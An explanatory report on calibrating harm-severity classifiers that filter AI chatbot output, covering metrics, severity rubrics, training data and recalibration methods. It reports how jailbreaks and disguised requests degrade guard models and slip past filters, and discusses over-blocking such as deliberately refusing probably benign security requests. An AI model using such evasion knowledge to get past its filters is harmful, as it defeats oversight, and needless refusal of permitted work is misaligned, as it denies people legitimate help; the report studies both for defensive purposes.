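# Calibrating harm-severity classifiers for rare catastrophic outcomes in output filtering

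## What does a harm-severity classifier do, and what does it mean for it to be calibrated?

A harm-severity classifier is a model that grades how harmful a piece of text is. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their chatbots and coding agents to score each user request together with the AI model's reply. An output filter then uses the score to allow or block the reply. Nearly all traffic is harmless. The strictest filters are meant for rare cases, such as real help with a biological weapon or a planned killing, and a company has few of these to test its scores against. Calibration concerns whether a score of 90% corresponds to a 90% chance that the exchange is harmful. Statisticians and doctors were studying calibration long before chatbots existed.

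### One exchange through the filter

Suppose a student asks Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, how a respiratory virus attaches to human cells. The request and the model's response together form one exchange. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files and web search results, so an attached document can trigger a block even if the student's own words would not. If the classifier's score stays below the threshold at which the system acts, the model begins to write.

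Many filters rescore a response as each token (a word or part of a word) or small batch of tokens arrives, and can cut the response off midway. Holding the response back until it was complete would let the filter judge it as a whole, but the user would have to wait. The classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe. *PGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that computes a probability for every risk category at each position, with separate thresholds for the request and the response.

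An answer that looks harmless on its own can look harmful alongside the question that prompted it, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. Paid testers found 13 serious ways past the old pair in 695,000 attempts and 2 past the new classifier in 226,000, about half the rate, though the second figure rests on only two cases. Training a classifier to read the response is also difficult. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that in typical datasets nearly every harmful response is harmful from its first token, so a classifier can do well by judging only the request.

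Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages. The first is a probe, a small calculation on the internal activations that the AI model already produces as it writes. The probe averages over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. When its score passes a threshold, a larger classifier also reads the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

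The system's response to a flag depends on the category. If the student's question crosses the threshold for biology, the system can pass it to a less capable fallback model, Opus 5. Fable 5.2 sends flagged requests about offensive hacking to the older Opus 4.8, but it blocks attempts to extract its hidden reasoning outright. Developers who use OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text and images for harm, can also send an exchange to a human reviewer. OpenAI tells them to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

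### Counting hits and false alarms

Take an invented month of 10,000 exchanges, of which 100 are truly harmful.

| | Truly harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all exchanges that are harmful, here 1%. Sensitivity is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, 80 of 278, or about 29%. The flag rate is the share of all exchanges that it flags, rightly or wrongly, 278 of 10,000, or 2.8%. A classifier with several grades has one such table for each grade. Precision falls as the base rate falls, and the base rate for catastrophic harms is far below 1%.

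Companies sometimes confuse these measures. Cunningham and colleagues report their 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused, which is a flag rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which summarizes the same work for general readers, reports it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which is a false positive rate. The two rates are nearly equal when almost all traffic is harmless, so the error matters little. Neither rate gives the sensitivity or the precision.

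### Ranking well and giving the right probability

Discrimination and calibration are separate measures of how good a classifier is. Discrimination is how well its scores rank harmful items above harmless ones. Calibration is how closely its scores match the actual frequency of harm, so about 10% of the items scored 10% should turn out to be harmful.

Suppose a classifier scores ten exchanges, two harmful and eight harmless. It gives both harmful ones 0.9 and all the harmless ones 0.7. The ranking is perfect, and a threshold of 0.8 would separate the two groups. But the scores are all wrong as probabilities, because none of the exchanges scored 0.7 is harmful and both of those scored 0.9 are. An operator who treats the scores as probabilities and blocks whatever is more likely than not to be harmful will block all ten. A second classifier that scores every exchange 0.2 is perfectly calibrated,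 since two in ten are harmful, but it is useless because it can't tell any exchange from another.

This happens with real instruments. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, notes that a model may discriminate perfectly and still give probabilities that are uniformly too high or too low. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe a comparison of two British models of the ten-year risk of heart disease, tested on two million patients. On a common measure of ranking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, QRISK2 scored 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776. But QRISK2 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20% predicted risk, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Choosing a model by ranking alone would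 therefore slightly favor the one that selects almost twice as many men for treatment.

Engineers who build filters also use "calibrate" to mean setting a classifier's threshold to reach a target flag rate. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, "calibrated" a classifier by moving its threshold until it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot use. This fixes the flag rate on those conversations, but it does not make a score of 0.9 correspond to a 90% chance of harm.

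### The usual measures, and why they miss the top grade

The simplest way to check calibration is with a reliability diagram, which groups items into bins by score and plots each bin's average score against the share of its items that were harmful. A calibrated classifier's points lie along the diagonal. The first classifier above has one point far below the diagonal, at a score of 0.7 and a frequency of 0, and one slightly above it, at a score of 0.9 and a frequency of 1.

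Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the picture into one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by how many items it holds:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{freq}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of items, *M* the number of bins, |*B*<sub>m</sub>| the number of items in bin *m*, freq the share of the bin's items that are harmful, and conf their average score. For the ten exchanges the sum is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, which is very bad. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) uses this form with ten bins of equal width. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) use a variant that bins the model's confidence in whichever label it chose, safe or unsafe, and compares it with the share of correct labels. When harm is rare, this variant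 mostly measures how often "safe" is right.

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the score *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, but the score mixes calibration with discrimination, which can mislead. The classifier with the perfect ranking gets 0.394 on the ten exchanges, while the useless one that always outputs 0.2 gets 0.16. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, found that the score's ranking of tests can shift inappropriately with the base rate. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives an example relevant to rare harm. If an event has a true probability of 10%, a model that predicts 0% has an expected Brier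 score of 0.1 and a model that predicts 25% has 0.1125, so the score favours the model that rules the event out.

Both measures average over all items, so errors on the rare exchanges at the top grade barely change them. Suppose 100 exchanges in a million are catastrophic. A classifier that gives every exchange a score of zero misses all 100, yet its ECE and Brier score are both 0.0001, which is close to perfect. Suppose another classifier gives 200 of the million exchanges a score of 0.9, and only 20 of those are catastrophic. Its scores are too high by 80 percentage points on the exchanges the filter acts on, but this adds only 0.00016 to its ECE.

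*TCE* (2023) trained five kinds of model on a heavily imbalanced set of web pages. Several of the ECE values were small enough to suggest simply picking the model with the lowest, but the paper's own test-based measure indicated that none of the models was well calibrated. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that predictions for rare events barely affect the Brier score, so the score favours naive systems. Wallace and Dahabreh, whose work is summarised in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), showed that models tend to underestimate the probability of the rare class even when overall calibration looks good.

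They proposed computing the Brier score separately for the two classes. The classifier that always answers zero then scores 0 on harmless exchanges and 1, the worst possible value, on harmful ones. This exposes the failure but still requires finding harmful examples. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. If 100 in a million exchanges are harmful, a random sample would need about two million labelled exchanges to contain 200 harmful ones.

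### Three meanings of a severity score

So far, a score has meant the probability that an exchange belongs to a harmful grade, but in practice people interpret these scores in at least three ways.

A classifier's score can express its confidence that the text breaks a rule. OpenAI defines its category scores as the model's confidence that the input contains content of that category. Many other moderation models are language models that answer "safe" or "unsafe", and Liu and colleagues describe how their score comes from the relative weight the model puts on those two words. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced that the company's scores now represented the probability of a policy violation more accurately. The performance table in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) covers only ranking, with values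 from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, so it can neither confirm nor refute that claim.

A score may instead express how bad the content is. Microsoft's filter grades hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content as safe, low, medium or high. It rates a fight in a novel as low-severity violence and a plan for a bombing as high. Google reports both probability and severity. In one example in its *Safety and content filters*, a response gets a probability of 0.95 for dangerous content and a severity of 0.43. In another, the model has instructions to be as mean as possible, and a user who has stubbed a toe asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe. The filter, at its strictest setting, blocks the answer as harassment, with a probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31, even though the request targets no person.

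The third meaning is the likelihood that someone will actually be harmed. This depends on who is asking, what they can do and what they could find elsewhere, and none of these three companies defines its score this way. The likelihood often can't be judged from the text alone. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A drug company and a poisoner could send the same question about venom, and a classifier that saw only the question would have to give both the same score.

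A classifier's confidence that a response is unsafe may not rise with the severity of the harm. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested this on responses that human annotators had graded at four levels of harm. For two existing moderation models, LlamaGuard3 and MD-Judge, the average probability of "unsafe" did not rise steadily from level to level, and LlamaGuard3's average was above 0.9 at all four. The researchers also had several responses of different severity for each of 279 requests. LlamaGuard3's probabilities put the responses in the wrong order for 56 requests, MD-Judge's for 70, and those of the researchers' own model, which had severity grades in its training data, for 80.

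Confusing confidence with severity leads to the wrong threshold. Raising the threshold on a confidence score from 0.5 to 0.9 lets through ambiguous cases, whether mild or terrible, and still blocks an obvious but trivial insult. An operator who makes this change may expect to let through mild cases, but a carefully disguised request for help with a weapon is likely to be among the ambiguous ones. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example of "The robot punched me", which might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though many would call the second more severe. Even within Google's cloud service, the word "high" has two meanings, because by default the programming interface blocks on probability and severity together, while the web console uses probability alone. A threshold for catastrophic harm needs both, because a 5% chance of a catastrophe can outweigh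 near-certainty of an insult.

### What medicine can and cannot lend

Doctors have long had to act on uncertain scores for rare and grave outcomes, knowing that many of the people they flag will turn out to be fine, and their methods for checking those scores carry over well to harm-severity classifiers. The comparison has two limits. First, malicious users try to evade classifiers, whereas patients rarely change their symptoms to stay under a threshold. Anthropic writes that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to keep finding new methods. Medical scores also drift, as Van Calster and colleagues describe, but because populations and treatments change. Second, medical outcomes eventually become known, such as whether a patient has a heart attack within ten years. A company that blocks a request seldom learns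 what the user would have done with the answer, so its classifier has to learn from judgements about text. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, a language model scored each response against a list of criteria, and the response counted as harmful if it got at least half the score of an answer from an unprotected model.

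## How is graded severity defined and labelled?

The people or models that label a harm-severity classifier's training texts need criteria for what makes one text worse than another. Microsoft bases severity on how bad it would be to show the text. BingoGuard uses the text's purpose, detail, reach and tone. For cybersecurity, Anthropic considers whether an answer would help attackers more than defenders.

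### What a higher grade means

The safe, low, medium and high grades in Microsoft's filter condense a scale from 0 to 7, which Microsoft applies to text in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. An operator can request a trimmed scale, which merges neighbouring levels in pairs and returns only 0, 2, 4 or 6. Images are graded only on the trimmed scale. Microsoft links the level to "the severity of the consequences of showing the flagged content".

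That definition suits dangerous knowledge less well than it suits a website deciding what its visitors should see. Direct instructions for harming particular people or groups are level 5 violence, while terrorist propaganda is level 6. In the four-grade version for AI output, Microsoft puts instructions for a violent act at medium, however many people the act could hurt, and extremist propaganda at high. An operator who blocks only "high" could stop a recruitment leaflet and let through a guide to an attack. The low grade for hate also groups praise for an identity group with stereotypes about one. The documentation calls the low threshold the "least restrictive" setting, although it flags the most content.

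Yin and colleagues, who built BingoGuard, wrote a separate rubric for each of 11 topics, including weapons, violent crime, privacy invasion and profanity. Level 0 is safe and levels 1 to 4 are increasingly harmful. Seven dimensions guide the levels:

- whether the intent is educational or malicious
- whether the text discusses, instructs or incites
- whether it affects one person or many
- how far the harm depends on context
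- whether it reports facts or gives opinions
- whether it warns against the harm or approves of it
- how graphic it is

For privacy invasion, level 1 is an explanation of the danger of data leaks, level 2 is a general description of hacking, level 3 is detailed instructions for attacking someone's privacy, and level 4 is a workable plan that could affect public order.

These levels are comparable within a topic but not between topics. Level 4, the top grade, includes detailed instructions for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons in the weapons topic. For profanity, it is a curse aimed at an identity group, and for intellectual property, it includes quoting song lyrics without a source. Even within the weapons topic, a text can reach level 4 just by expressing excitement about extreme weapons.

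Anthropic's four categories for cybersecurity requests aren't a simple scale of damage either. Anthropic published them in July 2026 for Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.2. The first category, prohibited use, covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems. Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, but Anthropic prohibits them because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks.

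High-risk dual use covers the routine work of professional security testers, such as breaking into a system or writing code that exploits a flaw, which attackers also do without permission. Anthropic blocks these requests until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust. Low-risk dual use leans towards defence and includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin, which means deliberately blocking some probably benign requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Benign use includes secure coding, installing patches and taking malware apart to study it.

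*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models are inconsistent about which cybersecurity requests they refuse. It proposes basing refusals on the content of the request and letting each organization tune the policy. This should make refusals more predictable, though the framework still can't distinguish a hired security tester from an attacker.

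The two rubrics also treat ambiguity differently. Yin and colleagues tell raters to choose the lowest plausible level, as with a response about "coke" that could mean cocaine or Coca-Cola. Anthropic's safety margin instead lets a request through only if it looks very clearly safe. Labels are better for calibration without such caution. If raters mark doubtful items as harmful to be safe, the scores will overstate the risk, and an operator who then sets a cautious threshold adds caution a second time.

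### From a rubric to training data

Public datasets contain few responses at a known level of severity, so Yin and colleagues generated their own. They took questions from existing datasets, 18,109 of them harmful, and fine-tuned a language model to write a harmful first response to each. Other chat models rewrote each response into four versions, one for each severity level. Human annotators kept only the versions that matched the rubric, which left 273, 502, 499 and 459 examples for levels 1 to 4. The researchers set some of these aside for testing and used the rest to train generators, one set for each level, which wrote new responses in bulk.

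The filtering was meant to make the training data harder. The researchers trained a first classifier and ran it on the new responses, starting at level 4 and working down to level 2. When it classified a response as safe, that response replaced an easier one in the training data. Some of these responses really were harmless, because the generators made mistakes, so the researchers also checked them with two existing moderation models, WildGuard and LlamaGuard3. If both models also classified the response as safe, the researchers put the original back. This removes bad labels, but it would also remove a dangerous response disguised well enough that all three models classified it as safe.

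The training set has 54,897 examples. The 35,575 questions and 16,722 of the responses are labelled safe or unsafe, and the other 2,600 responses have a severity level. Each harmful response takes the level of the generator that wrote it, without a human check. People checked the 988 test responses, 259 of which are at level 4.

On these, the finished classifier scored 78.4 out of 100 for severity on F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. GPT-4o, with five worked examples in its instructions, scored 54.3. When used only to detect unsafe responses, the classifier flagged 96.7% of level 4 responses but 19.3% of level 1 responses. The researchers had left level 1 out of that part of the training because other datasets may label such responses as safe.

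Yin and colleagues' own comparison doesn't support their claim that adding severity levels to the training significantly improves detection of harmful responses. On public benchmarks, the model scored 84.1 with the levels and 84.5 without them. On their own test, it scored 79.2 with them and 78.9 without. Learning to tell safe from unsafe did improve severity scores. A model trained on severity alone scored 69.3 for severity, nine points below the one trained on both.

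*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a single score from 0 to 100 so that each platform can choose its own threshold. To create the scores, a large language model, the judge, rated items from public data that had only safe and unsafe labels. Its rubric divides the range into five bands of 20 points: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. For user requests, the judge starts from a base of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 and adjusts it by a few points for details such as clear intent or vague wording. The score is therefore mostly a five-level grade, although it looks continuous.

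Some of the judge's scores contradicted the original labels. The researchers therefore squeezed the score of every safe item into the range 0 to 40 and that of every unsafe item into 40 to 100:

$$r = a_y + \frac{r'}{100}\,(b_y - a_y)$$

Here *r′* is the judge's score, *r* the adjusted score, and *a*<sub>y</sub> and *b*<sub>y</sub> the ends of the range for label *y*. A score of 70 becomes 28 if the item's label is safe and 82 if it is unsafe. Ding and colleagues call this calibration, but it makes scores agree with yes-or-no labels, not with how often harm occurs. It also changes scores that already agreed with their labels. For example, it moves an unsafe item with a score of 70 from the high band to the extreme one. Still, on 1,000 items that people had graded from scratch, the judge's agreement with them rose from 69.9% to 72.1% for requests and from 63.2% to 65.1% for responses.

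The last step was to train a smaller model to reproduce the adjusted scores, partly through reinforcement learning. The reward for each answer falls as the error grows relative to the largest error possible for that item. As a result, a miss of 20 points lowers the reward by 1.6 when the right score is 50 but by only 0.89 when it is 90. The finished classifier did well on the researchers' own benchmark, but its training penalised it less for mistaking extreme harm for high than for mistaking moderate harm for low.

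### A scale whose grades change with time

Anthropic has also drafted a scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards. It grades a technique instead of a single exchange. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on it with Anthropic. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has four axes:

- capability gain: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools
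- breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization: how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of it

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the grade is CJS-0. Otherwise the rater adds the four scores, and the total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends severity to rise exponentially, with each level several times more serious than the one below.

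Because the scores are added, a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another. A technique that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four, though the first could be much more dangerous. Adding the scores makes more sense if each axis is roughly logarithmic, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit" but gives no measurements showing whether a point on one axis is equivalent to a point on another.

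Raters can raise the computed severity level but never lower it. For example, they might raise it if a technique had exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software, even if the technique was otherwise narrow and unreliable. This helps protect against underrating a rare disaster, but the final levels will tend to be too high because every correction goes upwards.

Raters measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could, would get a high grade. The same jailbreak with the same output would get CJS-0 today, because every scanner already detects the flaw. Anthropic's categories for requests shift in a similar way, since finding a flaw counts as high-risk only if other widely available models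 can't easily find it.

Training labels therefore go out of date. A classifier trained on the 2021 grade would keep flagging something that no longer gives an attacker any advantage. Each label needs a date and a note of what it was measured against, and old examples need regrading as public tools improve. The scale is also changing. In November 2026, Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a jailbreak rating modelled on CVSS, the standard system for scoring software flaws.

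### Grades have an order but no distances

Severity grades are ordinal. Grade 4 is worse than grade 3, but the grades don't measure how much worse. Microsoft chose to number its levels 0, 2, 4 and 6, but the even spacing doesn't mean that severity rises in equal steps.

Suppose grades 1 to 4 stand for losses of 1, 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 units. One filter lets through 100 exchanges, all of grade 2. Another lets through 99 of grade 1 and one of grade 4. The second filter looks better by average grade, at 1.03 against 2.00, but its total loss is 1,000,099 units against 1,000 for the first.

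Averaging the possible grades of a single exchange causes the same problem. Suppose a classifier gives one exchange a 100% chance of being grade 3, and another a 90% chance of being grade 1 and a 10% chance of being grade 4. The first has an average grade of 3 and an expected loss of 1,000, while the second has an average grade of 1.3 and an expected loss of about 100,000. A filter that blocks at an average grade of 2 would stop the first and pass the second, even though the second's expected loss is about 100 times larger. A classifier should therefore report a probability for each grade, and the operator should weight each probability by the loss for that grade.

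Measures of error have the same weakness. Mistaking grade 2 for grade 1 and grade 4 for grade 3 are both one-grade errors, but the first understates the loss by 9 and the second by 999,000. An F1 score for severity ignores the distance between levels, so it would penalise Yin and colleagues' classifier no more for calling a level 4 response level 0 than for calling it level 3.

These losses are invented, and nobody knows the true ratios. Some statistics, such as the share of exchanges at grade 3 or above, don't depend on those ratios. But any operator who sets a threshold is weighing mild harms against grave ones, and one who uses the grade numbers as losses is assuming that a catastrophe is four times as bad as an insult.

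### How far raters agree

If two people can't agree on an item's grade, a classifier has no clear answer to learn. Researchers usually check agreement by having two raters grade the same items separately. In this invented example, they grade 100 exchanges.

| | Second rater: mild | Serious | Catastrophic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: mild | 72 | 8 | 0 | 80 |
| Serious | 8 | 6 | 2 | 16 |
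| Catastrophic | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 80 | 16 | 4 | 100 |

The raters agree on 80 of the 100 items, but two raters who grade most items as mild will often agree by chance. Given how often each rater uses each grade, chance alone would produce about 66.7 agreements. Cohen's kappa is the number of agreements above chance divided by the maximum possible number above chance, which here is (80 − 66.7) / (100 − 66.7), or 0.40. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement.

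Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}$$

*O*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of items that the first rater puts in grade *i* and the second in grade *j*, *E*<sub>ij</sub> is the number expected by chance, and *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the penalty. A common penalty is the square of the distance between the grades, which here is 1 for neighbouring grades and 4 for mild versus catastrophic. All 20 disagreements are between neighbouring grades, so the observed penalty is 20. The numbers expected by chance are 26.9 disagreements between neighbouring grades and 6.4 between mild and catastrophic, for a penalty of 52.5. Weighted kappa is 1 − 20/52.5, or 0.62.

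The two raters called six exchanges catastrophic between them but agreed on only two of those, despite a seemingly good agreement score of 0.62. The score also assumes that grades are equally spaced, so it penalizes confusing serious with catastrophic no more than confusing mild with serious. When the top grade is rare, researchers should report agreement on it separately, along with the number of items used to calculate it.

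Yin and colleagues had at least three raters grade each of 200 responses. Agreement was 0.53 on a version of kappa for several raters and 0.67 on an ordinal measure that gives credit for near misses. The gap suggests that many disagreements were between neighbouring levels, which isn't surprising, since the rubrics require raters to distinguish general instructions from detailed ones, and detailed from actionable. Most raters were co-authors, and outsiders might agree less.

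FlexGuard's judge model similarly ranked items much as people did, with a rank correlation above 0.8 (1 is a perfect match), but it assigned a different band from the human graders for roughly a third of items. The choice of judge also matters, because GPT-5 matched the human grades only about half the time.

Specialised subjects need raters who understand them. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a cut in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request is about hiding risk. A crowd worker who doesn't know the term would probably pass it, as would many filters. On the paper's test of financial, medical and legal requests, Microsoft's filter had an F1 of 14.1 and OpenAI's 0.5, against 93.3 for the paper's own classifier. Part of the gap arises because Microsoft's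 four categories don't cover financial deception.

To label their data cheaply, Choi et al. asked three language models from different companies to assign each item a category of harm, and kept only the items on which at least two agreed. Colleagues with banking experience then checked the financial test items. Agreement between the models and these reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.89 for requests and 0.98 for responses. These figures probably overstate agreement, because the reviewers were correcting labels they could already see. No doctors or lawyers checked the medical and legal items. The study shows that models can come close to experts in one field, but not how much an expert adds over a layperson, because it didn't test crowd workers.

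The models' votes also removed the 4.8% of specialised items for which no two models chose the same category. This makes the labels cleaner, but the classifier is trained on fewer ambiguous requests, which it will still receive after deployment.

### Can a classifier learn about catastrophes from invented ones?

These classifiers learn about the top grade almost entirely from machine-written examples. BingoGuard's severity training includes 637 responses at level 4, all from the generators. Of the 16,722 responses in its safe-or-unsafe training, 118 are harmful ones about weapons. The generators were small models that are unlikely to have known how to make a working biological weapon, and nobody reports checking whether their instructions were correct. They could more easily produce the other features the rubric associates with level 4, such as enthusiasm and a step-by-step format. A classifier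 trained on these examples could learn to recognise an enthusiastic tone and miss a truly dangerous answer that reads like a dry laboratory protocol.

Some evidence supports this worry. Choi and colleagues found that some filters flagged more harmful requests when the requests were disguised with known jailbreak methods. They suspect that these filters reacted to the odd form of the disguise rather than to the harmful meaning. Good results on BingoGuard's own test don't rule this out, because the test responses came from the same batch of machine-written text as the examples used to train the generators.

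The case for synthetic examples is that real catastrophic ones are too scarce to train on and too dangerous to collect. A classifier also has only to rank dangerous help above ordinary technical help, so it can learn without complete, working recipes, and real examples of ordinary technical text are plentiful. Synthetic examples do seem to teach some of this. When Choi and colleagues removed the specialised examples from their training data, F1 on specialised requests fell from 93.3 to 85.3. However, the test requests were also synthetic, and the researchers caution that such data may not capture the variety of live queries. Attacks by people, such as those by Anthropic's paid testers on its classifiers, are a stronger test because the attackers aren't copying the generator's style.

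This reply works for ranking but not for calibration, because the researchers choose how common the top grade is in their data. Level 4 makes up about a quarter of BingoGuard's severity training data, and the extreme grade makes up an eighth of FlexGuard's benchmark. If 100 in a million exchanges in live traffic are catastrophic, a classifier trained on data where the rate is one in four will give probabilities that are far too high, even if it ranks every exchange correctly. Correcting them requires an estimate of the real base rate, which adding more invented examples can't provide.

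## Do the scores of current moderation classifiers match the risk?

The scores of current moderation classifiers mostly don't match the risk. On public benchmarks, the confidence of a typical guard model (a language model trained to label text safe or unsafe) differs from its accuracy by roughly 10 to 25 percentage points. Simple corrections can close much of that gap if the operator has labelled examples that resemble its real traffic. The main published evaluations offer almost no evidence on whether the scores match the risk for catastrophic exchanges.

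### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models, all of which can classify responses and six of which can also classify requests. They calculated ECE from each model's confidence in its chosen label, using 15 bins. They left out commercial moderation services because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for requests, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses, from MD-Judge. The highest average was about 28% for both requests and responses. The paper treats an ECE above 10% as poor. Its main finding is that guard models are overconfident. On one set of test requests, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with at least 90% confidence. But the appendix lists only six of the nine models as overconfident. The exceptions are MD-Judge and the two Aegis models, and this difference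 matters when choosing a correction.

Jailbreaks made calibration much worse. WildGuard's ECE was 6.3% on plain harmful requests from HarmBench and 34.9% on disguised ones, although its F1 on the disguised requests was still 92.8. The other five models had ECEs between 40% and 69% on the disguised requests. Calibration also depended on which AI model wrote the response. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. Those two groups held only 69 and 45 responses, so the figures are rough, but a company that puts a new AI model behind an old filter should recheck the filter's calibration.

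One cause may be that guard models partly score the request when asked to score the response. The researchers paired requests with a blank response and asked three Llama Guard models whether the response was safe. The average probability of "safe" was about 63% when the request was safe and between 16% and 29% when it was unsafe. A blank response is harmless either way, so the request must have affected the scores.

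### Turning a score into a probability

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression convert a classifier's scores into better probabilities without changing the classifier. They learn the conversion rule from labelled examples outside its training data.

Temperature scaling starts by converting a score *p* into log-odds, *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 for a score of 50%. It then divides by a number *T*, the temperature, and converts back:

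$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

The engineer chooses the *T* that maximises the probability the corrected scores give to the true labels, a criterion that penalises confident mistakes heavily. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 50%. With *T* = 2, for example, 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.90 becomes 0.75 and 0.20 becomes 0.33.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every exchange by the same positive number, which doesn't change their ranking, and neither does converting the results back to probabilities. It therefore can't correct a classifier that ranks a dangerous answer below a harmless one.

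Temperature scaling also leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, which is a serious limitation when harm is rare. If only one in ten exchanges scored 0.9 is harmful, the right score is 0.1, but no temperature can move 0.9 below 0.5.

Platt scaling can, because it adds an offset:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}}$$

The engineer fits *a* and *b* to the labelled examples by logistic regression. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −4.39, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.1. The ranking stays the same as long as *a* is positive. Correcting for a different base rate also adds a constant to the log-odds.

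Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It sorts the examples from lowest to highest score and starts with each outcome, 0 or 1, as its own estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, it merges the two and takes their average, and it repeats this until the estimates never fall. Suppose five exchanges have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the second, fourth and fifth are harmful. The second and third are out of order, so they merge, and the estimates become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. As in this example, isotonic regression can give different scores the same estimate, but it never reverses their order.

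This flexibility requires a lot of data. In the example, the method assigns a 100% probability of harm to any score of 0.8 or more, based on only two exchanges. When harmful examples are scarce, a filter depends most on the highest step, which has the least evidence behind it. Temperature scaling estimates one number and Platt scaling two, so they work better with small samples.

The ranking guarantee applies only to a single safe-or-unsafe score. With several grades, temperature scaling preserves each exchange's most likely grade, but it can change which exchange looks more likely to be catastrophic. Suppose one exchange has probabilities of 40% mild, 40% serious and 20% catastrophic, and another has 81%, 1% and 18%. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The chance of catastrophe becomes 26% for the first exchange and 30% for the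 second, so their order reverses. An operator who recalibrates a graded classifier this way should recheck its ranking on the top grade.

### Where corrections helped and where they failed

Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each guard model on XSTest, a set of 450 requests, and applied it unchanged to the other benchmarks. Average ECE on responses fell for eight of the nine models, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. It rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, which wasn't overconfident before this adjustment.

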